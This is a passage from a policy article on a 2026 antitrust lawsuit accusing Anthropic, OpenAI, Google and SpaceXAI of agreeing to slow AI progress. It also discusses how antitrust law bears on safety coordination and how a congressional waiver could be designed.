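Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to labs asking Congress for regulation (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They built their complaint from the companies' public statements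 (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). To win, they will have to show that those statements amount to an agreement, since competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately.

Sacks accused the labs of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". A joint slowdown would resemble a cartel in one way, because each lab could earn money from its existing models for longer before replacing them. But it would also give companies outside the agreement time to catch up, so the labs would have a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone. They would want the same rules if they were sincerely worried about safety, because a dangerous model from an outsider would do just as much harm. Their support for a universal slowdown is therefore weak evidence of their motives.

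Much joint safety work does not require a slowdown. Labs can warn one another about a security flaw without discussing prices or release dates, and Ball notes that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, already helps them share information. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more of this work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead (2026) also thought, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, that policymakers already had the tools to relieve labs' fears of liability. A coordinated pause is harder, and in June Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

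If Congress grants a waiver, it should list the kinds of safety information that labs may share, and exclude prices, customers and release dates. A government that wants slower releases can require them through a published rule, which would also bind companies that had not joined the talks. The Interstate Commerce Commission approved railroads' rate agreements leniently under the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, so the Justice Department would be a safer supervisor than an agency that works with the labs every day. Amodei's version would not require an official to take part in the labs' discussions, but Congress could require one to attend and keep a record. The waiver should also expire after a year or two, so that the labs have to show what safety work it made possible before Congress renews it.
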